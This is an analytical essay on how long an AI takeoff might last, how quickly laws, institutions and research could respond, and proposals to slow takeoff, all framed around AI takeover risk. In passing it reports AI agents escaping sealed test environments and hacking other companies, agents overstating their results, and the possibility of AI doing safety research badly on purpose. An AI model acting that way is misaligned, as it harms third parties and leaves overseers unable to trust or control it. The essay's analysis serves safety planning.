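Even if AI did most of the thinking, experiments and human checking would still limit how fast a safety project could go. Suppose a project would have taken twelve months before AGI: eight for design, coding and analysis, three for running experiments, and one for people to check the results. If AI did the first part 50 times faster, that part would take about five days. If it also chose experiments well enough to cut the computing time by a factor of 2.3, as Opus 5.5 did, the whole project would take about two and a half months. People could not finish it in a one-month takeoff, but they could do almost five such projects in a row in a year. Making the AI think another ten times faster would save less than a week per project.

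Experiments could take even longer if safety researchers had to compete for chips with people building the next system. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that may remain once agents have better judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents in OpenAI's research organisation already do 3.1 working days of labour for every eight hours of human labour. This figure measures effort, not results. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks agents can't do.

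Checking the results may be the hardest part to speed up. The agents in the Epoch AI test overstated what they had achieved, and those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues presented weak negative results as real findings. In *TasteVal*, the best human experts measured how much a result varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A careful reviewer can catch these ordinary research mistakes. Cotra's plan to use AI for protective work during takeoff also has to allow for systems that do the research badly on purpose.

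For now, checking AI's research takes less time than doing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with them. But they expect AI to produce ideas that are much harder to verify if people reward it only for results. People would then have to choose between using safety methods they didn't understand and spending a growing share of takeoff working out whether to trust them.

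## How quickly society responds without preparation

The second premise of the argument for intermediate takeoffs is that other people will do the necessary safety work unprompted if they have enough time. This requires people to react to a gradually growing danger and finish reacting before takeoff ends, so a ten-year takeoff would be too fast if the response took eleven years.

### Sudden and creeping dangers

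People may be better at stopping a sudden danger than a gradual one. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, likewise examined fears that its collider could destroy the Earth. Both cases involved one identifiable project and a clear moment after which it would be too late. A fast takeoff might look similar if people knew which project was about to cause it.

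In a slow takeoff, each new AI system is only slightly more capable than the last one, which caused no catastrophe, so releasing the new one seems reasonable. If each of 50 releases carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, people might not find any single release alarming, but the combined risk would be about 39 per cent. Every release that goes well also makes warnings about AI less credible, even if AI has yet to reach a dangerous level of ability. People may also stop checking AI's work as it improves, just as they don't check a calculator's sums by hand.

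By the time the danger is obvious, society may also depend on AI too much to give it up. Most technologies that people have abandoned were not worth much to them. Airships were losing to aeroplanes before the Hindenburg disaster, and chemical weapons achieve little against a prepared army. Some countries have given up nuclear weapons, but no major nuclear power has cut its arsenal far enough to weaken its deterrent. Countries did restrict DDT, a useful pesticide, but only after it had visibly devastated several species of birds.

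If AI follows this pattern, a slow takeoff could provide years of warning that people don't use, and early preparation would still be valuable. But the historical evidence is thin. The physicists concluded that the nuclear test and the collider were safe, so nobody found out whether a less reassuring answer would have stopped either project. Gradual dangers also give people repeated chances to respond. Regulators often recall drugs as evidence of harm accumulates, and governments have greatly reduced acid rain, though they have done much worse on climate change. A slow takeoff probably makes a good response more likely, but only if institutions are competent enough to use the time.

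People have become alarmed about AI even though progress has been gradual. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. These incidents added to existing worries, and in September executives of several major AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown, but turning concern into action has been harder.

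### Concern ahead of action

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Other polls found similar majorities. In May, 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

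Congress had plenty of proposals by then. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft as one of a growing number. But in September, Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November midterm elections, and probably in the session after them too. He still planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch". In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

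One reason for the delay may be that voters care about AI, but less than about other issues. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent favoured more regulation, up six points since December 2025, but AI still ranked below inflation and the economy. Neither party has an obvious advantage on AI. In the poll that Labow describes, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans.

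Most Americans already want the government to do more about AI, so more alarm during takeoff might achieve less than expected. A crisis could still make AI the public's top priority, but these polls can't test that.

### How long AI laws take

The time from a bill's introduction to its taking effect gives a rough measure of how fast legislatures respond. The table compares three laws.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or in force | Main duties apply | Time from proposal to duties |
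|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | Just under 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |

The European Union applied parts of its law sooner. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due in August 2026, and the rules for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices were due in August 2027. But the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months and those for built-in systems by a year because, according to the law firm CMS,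 the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities.

The EU made this change much faster than it had made the original law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. European legislators can evidently act in about eight months when they have a fixed deadline. But they were mainly giving companies more time, which probably met less resistance than a new restriction would have.

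SB 53 looks quick because California had already spent a year arguing about a stronger bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* records that SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. But Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* dates the effort to February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would originally have made developers test their most powerful models for hazardous capabilities before release. Counting from SB 1047, which served as preparation for SB 53, California took nearly two years to bring a weaker law into force.

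New York's RAISE Act shows that much can remain to be done after a governor signs a law. The bill was introduced in the state senate on 27 March 2025 and passed on 12 June, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*. Governor Hochul signed it six months later, on 19 December. The law creates an office to enforce it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, nine months after signing. The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

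If a one-year takeoff had begun when lawmakers introduced SB 53, the law would have taken effect in the final week. The RAISE Act would have taken effect nine months too late. Both laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. A law that stopped a company from training or releasing a system would probably meet more opposition.

These three are also among the successes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) counts well over 1,000 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which just over 100 became law. But lawmakers were not responding to an emergency, and governors can sometimes act without them. In July 2026 Hochul used an executive order to impose a year-long moratorium on building large data centres. In a crisis, officials would probably rely on powers like these, which are quick to use but limited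 to what existing law allows.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines show

The Covid-19 vaccines are an example of a fast technical response. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. *Emerging Therapeutic Modalities against COVID-19* records that Moderna's vaccine entered clinical trials on 16 March, 65 days later. The United Kingdom authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States authorised Moderna's on 18 December, just over eleven months after the sequence was published.

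The first 65 days depended on years of earlier research. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers had already found ways to stop mRNA from causing too much inflammation and to deliver it into cells inside particles of fat. They also knew how to stabilise the spike, which easily changes shape. Moderna's version has two altered amino acids that hold it in the shape it takes before it fuses with a cell, according to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Scientists developed this change while working on the coronavirus that causes MERS and published it in 2017. When they received the new virus's genetic sequence, they could put it into a largely finished design.

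Testing took most of the remaining nine months. The second phase of Moderna's trials began in May and the third in July, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. The final analysis found the vaccine 94.1 per cent effective, based on 196 cases of Covid-19 among some 30,000 participants. More money could not have produced that result before enough participants had caught the disease. But governments saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before the trials ended.

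The Covid-19 vaccines fit the argument that preparation matters most in intermediate takeoffs. The earlier research behind them took years, and turning it into an authorised vaccine took about eleven months. That research could not have helped in an emergency that lasted a month. In one that lasted a decade, other researchers would have had time to catch up, since the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, the previous record, took only about four years.

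But the case also shows that people can improvise quickly. By 5 May 2020, less than four months after the sequence appeared, the World Health Organization listed more than 100 vaccine candidates in preclinical development and seven in clinical trials. Chinese companies made vaccines from killed virus, a method more than a century old, and China approved one by the end of the year. These vaccines generally protected people less well than the mRNA ones, but the world would still have had a vaccine within about a year if nobody had studied mRNA. The earlier mRNA research made the response better and somewhat faster, but the response was possible because of the general capacity to develop vaccines.

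AI safety has less of this general capacity. Vaccine developers had factories, experienced regulators and an accepted way to test whether a product worked. People improvising a response to dangerous AI would have to create some of these first, and there is no equivalent of a clinical trial for showing that a superhuman AI is safe. So the speed of vaccine development is probably an optimistic guide to how quickly society could respond to dangerous AI.

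Other parts of the Covid response moved at different speeds. The US Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief 76 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first sent American laboratories faulty test kits, which delayed testing by weeks while the virus spread undetected. Quick attention and money did not guarantee a competent response.

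### What AI could speed up

During takeoff, AI would help people respond, so past delays may be a poor guide, depending on what caused them. Moderna's vaccine received American authorisation 342 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and 277 of those days came after the first trial dose. If AI had cut the time before that dose from 65 days to a week, the vaccine would have arrived only 17 per cent sooner. Better predictions of side effects might have justified shorter trials, but regulators would have needed good reasons to trust those predictions.

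AI would save even less time on laws like the RAISE Act, which took effect more than eighteen months after the legislature passed it. In the first six months, negotiators made significant changes that brought it closer to California's law, as MultiState explains. The state spent the following year setting up enforcement. AI could help with drafting and administration, but it could also help companies lobby against a bill, and elections and legislative sessions would still happen on fixed schedules.

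Research could speed up far more. Suppose that people have done 5,000 researcher-years of safety work when takeoff begins, and that the leading company has AI equivalent to 100,000 capable people, as in Cotra's example. If the company assigned 100 of them to safety, matching the existing work would take 50 years. Assigning 10,000 would cut that to six months, and assigning 50,000 would cut it to about five weeks. The mobilisation time for research would then depend mainly on how the company divided its AI labour, and past cases are little guide to that. The calculation treats all research as equally useful, although experiments and human checking would slow some of it down.

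### A range for mobilisation time

Safety research has been growing quickly even without a takeoff. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 744 papers on AI safety in 2025, more than the roughly 585 they accepted from 2019 to 2024 combined. These counts are rough because a language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts. They suggest that outsiders will join in, since only about one in six of the 2026 papers had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

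However, much of this growth may be in the wrong areas. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted from 2019 to 2026, 657 were about interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Only 34 were mainly about scheming and deception, and nine about controlling AI that people don't fully trust. These figures are consistent with Wentworth's worry that others will neglect the hidden problems, although many researchers publish elsewhere. Total research could double in less than a year while the most important parts took much longer to double.

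For laws and institutions, the nearest equivalent to mobilisation time is how long people take to build something as good as what others could have prepared in advance. The table gives rough estimates of this time, starting from a warning that most people accept.

| Response | Likely time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weeks to months | Covid-19, and the reaction to AI incidents in 2026 |
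| Money | Two months to a year | Covid-19 relief |
| Law | One to two years for reporting rules, longer for strict limits | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act |
| Competent action | One to five years | Slow staffing in New York and late standards in the EU |

A reasonable estimate of the response time for safety work as a whole is one to three years. Research alone might take less than six months if companies redirected a lot of AI labour to it, while setting up a capable regulator might take five years or more. The estimate is a judgement based on a few cases, none of which involved a takeoff. It includes the earlier formula's two-year placeholder. If activation takes six months, this range implies that safety work has the most leverage in takeoffs lasting roughly eight to fifteen months.

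It also gives a rough idea of how slow a takeoff must be for society to improvise. If others work at a steady rate, they will have done three-quarters of all the work after three mobilisation times, here three to nine years. Improvised work would probably outweigh early work in a ten-year takeoff, but early work could still be half of the total in a three-year one.

Society would respond faster after a clear early accident, especially one that could plausibly have been much worse. Bills that lawmakers had already drafted and debated would also speed up the response, though these are a form of preparation. Political conflict would slow it down. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so a state that acted quickly might have to defend its law in court before enforcing it.

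Secrecy could matter more than any of these. The world knew about the new coronavirus within weeks, but a company might keep its most capable AI secret for months. If outsiders learned of a one-year takeoff only in its ninth month, even a response that took only six months would come too late.

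## How likely an intermediate takeoff is, and whether it can be brought about

Even if leverage peaks in takeoffs of about a year, it might be better to prepare for other lengths that are more likely. The table multiplies three values of V, the leverage of early work in the earlier formula, by invented probabilities.

| Length of takeoff | V | Probability | V × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.30 | 40 per cent | 0.12 |
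| 12 months | 0.44 | 20 per cent | 0.09 |
| 48 months | 0.30 | 40 per cent | 0.12 |

Leverage is highest in a twelve-month takeoff, but work aimed at either a three-month or a four-year takeoff does about a third more good in expectation than work aimed at a twelve-month one. If the three-month and four-year takeoffs stay equally likely, the twelve-month takeoff becomes the best target once its probability passes about 25 per cent.

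All three lengths count as intermediate, so the example compares targets within the intermediate range. Far outside that range, a one-week takeoff has a V of only 0.04 and would have to be eleven times as likely as a one-year takeoff to be an equally good target. A twelve-year takeoff, with a V of 0.14, would have to be about three times as likely, and someone who expects AI to progress slowly could well believe that it is. An emergency plan that worked in all three takeoffs in the table would have an expected value of 0.33.

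### Forecasts of takeoff length

Ryan Greenblatt gave one of the more precise forecasts in early 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He uses "AI R&D parity" to mean the point when the leading AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers and programmers than by going back to the AI of 2020. If parity arrives before 2035, his median estimate is that AI will take about 1.75 more years to beat the top human experts at any work they can do remotely, including research in every important field.

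Greenblatt's period isn't quite takeoff as defined here. It may start before AGI, since people could still be useful to AI research at parity, and that would make it longer than takeoff. But it ends with AI that beats the top experts, which may still fall short of superintelligence, and that would make it shorter. It isn't obvious which effect is bigger.

Subtracting one published median date from another will probably overestimate the length of takeoff. Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, twice his median for the gap itself. Both figures can be right, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. Suppose the first milestone is 2, 4 or 12 years away and the second follows 1, 2 or 9 years later, with every combination equally likely. The median gap is 2 years, but the median dates of the two milestones are 4 and 11 years away, a difference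 of 7 years.

Greenblatt also expects a shorter gap if parity comes sooner, for example in mid-2028 rather than 2034.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) makes a similar forecast with less precise definitions. Earlier in the year Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

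A takeoff could also happen without AI getting any cleverer. Google DeepMind's paper *From AGI to ASI*, as described in a Chinese press report (新智元, *谷歌官宣3万字路线图*, 2026), considers what happens if developers can run 1,000 copies of a human-level AI and the number grows tenfold every year. After five years there would be 100 million copies, which could share what they know and think much faster than people. The paper would count them together as a superintelligence. The scenario extrapolates from growth in computing power, and the press report also lists six obstacles that might get in the way. But the scenario suggests that takeoff needn't last decades even if AI turns out to be poor at improving itself.

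Toby Ord, who wrote with Cotton-Barratt about takeoff speeds in 2014, doubts that self-improvement will make takeoff fast. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that it probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps building better AI at an increasing pace, though he finds one credible. He thinks this depends largely on whether progress comes from trying small changes and keeping the ones that work, which current models may manage, or from rare creative ideas, which he thinks they haven't yet shown they can produce. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he can't rule out that it is nine months away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science and technology.

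Ord also gives a reason why even an intelligence explosion might not complete the takeoff quickly. He compares a superintelligence fresh from the data centre to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. Learning a company's culture or living through a business cycle takes calendar time, and extra copies of the AI can't experience events that haven't happened. He estimates that the AI would need six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. This lag could spread the economic effects of takeoff over a much longer period. It is less reassuring about safety, since an AI might be dangerous long before it could do senior jobs well.

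Forethought has concentrated on whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving software alone. This matters for takeoff length because AI could test new software within days or weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one reason for doubt, which is that some techniques help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the supply of chips stopped growing, gains from scaling up would stop too, so past software progress would overstate what AI could achieve on a fixed supply. Davidson thinks this effect is real but small, because companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and their computing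 power doesn't grow much in that time. He would like them to publish the data that would settle how large the effect is.

Estimating a rough probability for an intermediate takeoff requires a spread as well as a median. This estimate uses Greenblatt's 1.75 years as the median and assumes an 80 per cent chance that the true length is within a factor of ten of it, or between about two months and seventeen and a half years. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability is 54 per cent for a takeoff of three months to four years, 14 per cent for a shorter one and 32 per cent for a longer one. If the 80 per cent chance instead applies to a factor of four, the probability of an intermediate takeoff rises to 74 per cent.

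If we use the wider spread and set V at roughly 0.4 for intermediate takeoffs and 0.2 for shorter and longer ones, the expected values are 0.03 for shorter takeoffs, 0.22 for intermediate ones and 0.06 for longer ones. Longer takeoffs would have to be twice as likely as intermediate ones to be as good a target, and someone who shares Ord's doubts could reasonably think they are. The forecasts of fast progress are also less independent than they look, because the forecasters discuss their work with one another and rely on some of the same evidence from inside the laboratories.

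### What the laboratories' evidence shows

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and the estimate drops to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

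Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The findings also mainly concern well-specified tasks, where AI tends to do best.

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't by itself show that an explosion has begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when reasoning models arrived and reinforcement learning got more emphasis, and AI did far less AI research then than it does now. This speedup shows that a new method can make progress faster without setting off an explosion. Anthropic's doubling comes on top of it, since METR's comparison period starts at about the same point.

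In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited AI's help, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors.

Such help could be important without speeding up progress, for example if it only made up for ideas getting harder to find. A company can also release models more often without its best model improving any faster. An interview remark gives no figure to compare with METR's.

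Anthropic and OpenAI have also published records showing that their models' pretraining loss, which measures error in predicting text before later training, has fallen over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it can't show the overall pace of progress. A fall in loss also doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power. If the improvement came mostly from algorithms, a software-driven explosion would be more plausible, though a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the search for better algorithms.

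None of this evidence measures takeoff length, which depends on how the speed-up changes next. For example, suppose getting from AGI to superintelligence would take ten years at the pace before the speed-up.

| Pace of progress during takeoff | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| The old pace | 10 years |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 5 years |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles after every two years' worth of progress | Just under 2 years |
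| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles after every six months' worth of progress | About 6 months |

The last three cases look the same on the first day. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which favours the compounding cases, at least for a while.

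O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. According to his post, Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive, but overall progress was only twice as fast. If research alternates between human work and waiting, these figures imply that waiting used to take about 45 per cent of the time. Even infinitely fast researchers would then speed up progress only 2.2 times. If AI also chose experiments well enough to cut the waiting by a factor of 2.3, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, the limit would rise to about five times, and the ten years of progress would take two. The twelvefold figure is too unreliable for a precise estimate, since people often overrate how much a tool helps them. But the calculation shows how a large speed-up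 in research labour could still produce an intermediate takeoff instead of one lasting weeks.

### Making takeoff longer

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think people should try to change how long takeoff lasts, not only predict it. They advise assuming a fast takeoff only for direct technical work. They think it is a mistake to assume one when choosing a strategy, because the strategy may affect how likely a fast takeoff is.

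Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example of how this can reverse a conclusion. Safety researchers had argued against AI modelled on the brain because it would be hard to understand and control. That is a good objection if takeoff will be fast anyway. But an AI that nobody can understand may also be worse at redesigning itself, which would slow takeoff. Because they think a slow takeoff is so much safer, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people should perhaps prefer the brain-like approach.

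Lengthening a very short takeoff also makes readiness more valuable. The next table compares researchers who can start work at once with those who need three months to get started. It uses the earlier estimates based on Bostrom's phases of safety research, in which the risk is 50 per cent when AGI arrives.

| Change in the length of takeoff | Fall in risk if researchers are prepared | Fall in risk if they are not |
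|---|---|---|
| From 1 month to 3 months | 8.2 percentage points | None |
| From 3 months to 1 year | 8.5 percentage points | 19.4 percentage points |
| From 1 year to 10 years | 9.7 percentage points | 11.7 percentage points |

Adding two months to a one-month takeoff reduces risk by more than eight points if researchers are prepared, but not at all if they would spend that time getting organised. So efforts to lengthen such a takeoff and efforts to prepare for it make each other more useful. In longer takeoffs they partly replace each other, because unprepared researchers use the extra time to catch up.

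In the formula, V rises from 0.14 to 0.30 when a takeoff lengthens from one month to three, but falls from 0.40 to 0.30 when it lengthens from two years to four. It falls because early work matters less when other people are doing more. Their doing more is good, so the fall is no reason to avoid a longer takeoff.

Starting takeoff sooner might make it last longer. Some people argue that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it begins while only a few companies can build advanced AI and before huge amounts of unused computing power accumulate. They would accept less time before takeoff to get more time during it, when governments can see what they are regulating.

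Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how long takeoff would otherwise last. Suppose people give up six months of research before AGI to gain three months during takeoff. On Bostrom's figures, the six months would have removed 3 to 5 per cent of the risk. Adding three months to a one-month takeoff removes about 24 per cent, so the exchange is well worth making. Adding them to a three-year takeoff removes only 1 to 3 per cent, so keeping the six months would have been better.

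However, takeoff speed probably depends more on the technology than on anyone's choice, so a company that hurried might start takeoff early without making it slow. A slow takeoff that started later would be even safer, if people could manage it. A company that already wants to move quickly also has an obvious interest in believing that speed is safe.

Bostrom also favours delaying after AGI arrives rather than before. When people in his model can choose both the date of AGI and the length of the pause after it, the best choice is often to hurry to AGI and then wait, because safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system. He thinks small changes to the pause plausibly matter more than similar changes to the date. They may also be easier to make, because a few company leaders or officials could control the pause, whereas the date depends on technical difficulty and intense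 competition. The advice to hurry, unlike the case for extra time just after AGI arrives, depends on counting only people alive today.

### Whether anyone could slow it down safely

By late 2026 there were several concrete proposals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

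In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computers, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move capacity to other uses. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and serves more customers instead. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want people to use the year to set up something more durable.

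That estimate is about when the explosion starts, not how long it lasts. A year's delay beforehand would give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't help preparations that were already in place and needed a longer takeoff to work. If companies kept to the cap during takeoff, the cap would presumably lengthen takeoff too, because the AIs doing the research would have fewer chips to run on and to use for experiments.

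Any such limit requires outsiders to know what companies are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. In the case METR's report describes, Anthropic shared a lot of evidence with the evaluators but kept most of the important parts from everyone else because they could help competitors. Under a similar arrangement, rival companies and foreign governments would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing most of the important evidence.

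Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. He told Wiblin that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, someone worked out that they could saw the planes in half and leave the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. He expects an agreement between the United States and China to become more plausible if progress is gradual, because increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible, but an agreement is also less urgent in a slower takeoff.

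Slowing down could also do harm. Bostrom lists many ways it might, but he doesn't estimate how likely each is. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later when it matters. Work might move to less careful developers or to secret military projects. A government might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep that apparatus afterward.

The most relevant danger is that a pause meant to bring about an intermediate takeoff could lead to a fast one instead. If companies stopped training more capable models while the supply of chips grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would have more than six times as much computing power available after two years. Once the pause ended, they might go through stages in months that would otherwise have taken years.

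Ord accepts this risk, but prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Governments could stop chips from piling up by restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. He also thinks a moratorium could get easier to maintain over time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end. If he is wrong about that, a long moratorium would leave more computing power available when it ended than a short one would.

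A short pause near the end avoids most of this build-up, but someone has to notice that the end is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If people took that long to agree that a threshold had been crossed, a three-month takeoff would be over before the pause began.

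## Whether the answer depends on who is working and towards what

Even if a typical preparation has the most leverage when takeoff lasts months to a few years, not everyone has to aim at that scenario. In Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that the best scenario to aim at depends on whether a person contributes skills or money, and whether they want to prevent an AI takeover or improve the future if none happens.

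They compare three dates by which AI research might become fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They find a peak at the middle date. This result is about when full automation arrives, not how long takeoff lasts, though some of the reasons for it apply to both.

### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill call the good done by preventing AI takeover "takeover impact" and the good done by improving the future "trajectory impact". Alignment research mainly has takeover impact, while preventing a few people from using AI to stage a coup mainly has trajectory impact.

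Let p be the chance of avoiding takeover and v the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 0 is as bad as takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Then:

takeover impact = increase in p × v

trajectory impact = increase in v × p

Someone working to raise p or v mostly has to take the other as given, and their impact is proportional to it. Suppose p is 60 per cent and v is 0.2. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.002 to the expected value of the future, and raising v by 0.01 adds 0.006. Raising v by 0.01 may be much harder, though, so trajectory work isn't necessarily three times as good.

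Both p and v vary between scenarios. People who recommend focusing on short timelines often point out that the risk is higher in those scenarios and that fewer people will have worked on it. Those are reasons to think p could rise a lot, but not reasons to think the future would be worth as much.

### Researchers, funders and the longer view

Taylor and MacAskill find that a range of two to ten years is best for work against takeover. Within that range, direct work has the most leverage at the short end, at least for researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately. Such people are scarce if little time remains, and there isn't time to train many more.

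Funders, by contrast, should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to build organisations. Their resources may also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism movement, which has long supported AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. Other people's resources would grow too, so a funder's leverage would rise by much less.

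The end of 2027 is about a year away, so someone who needs a year to learn the field can do almost nothing to help in that scenario. The scenario is still possible, though. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its earlier scenario *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, by mid-2027 the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Fully automating AI research would require more than this coding ability.

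According to Taylor and MacAskill, trajectory work does best on timelines of more than ten years, mainly because p is higher when researchers and governments have had longer to work on preventing takeover. However, a later AI might be trained by a method that makes it harder to give it human values. Current systems learn from human writing first, which may make this easier than if developers had trained them from scratch to win games like StarCraft.

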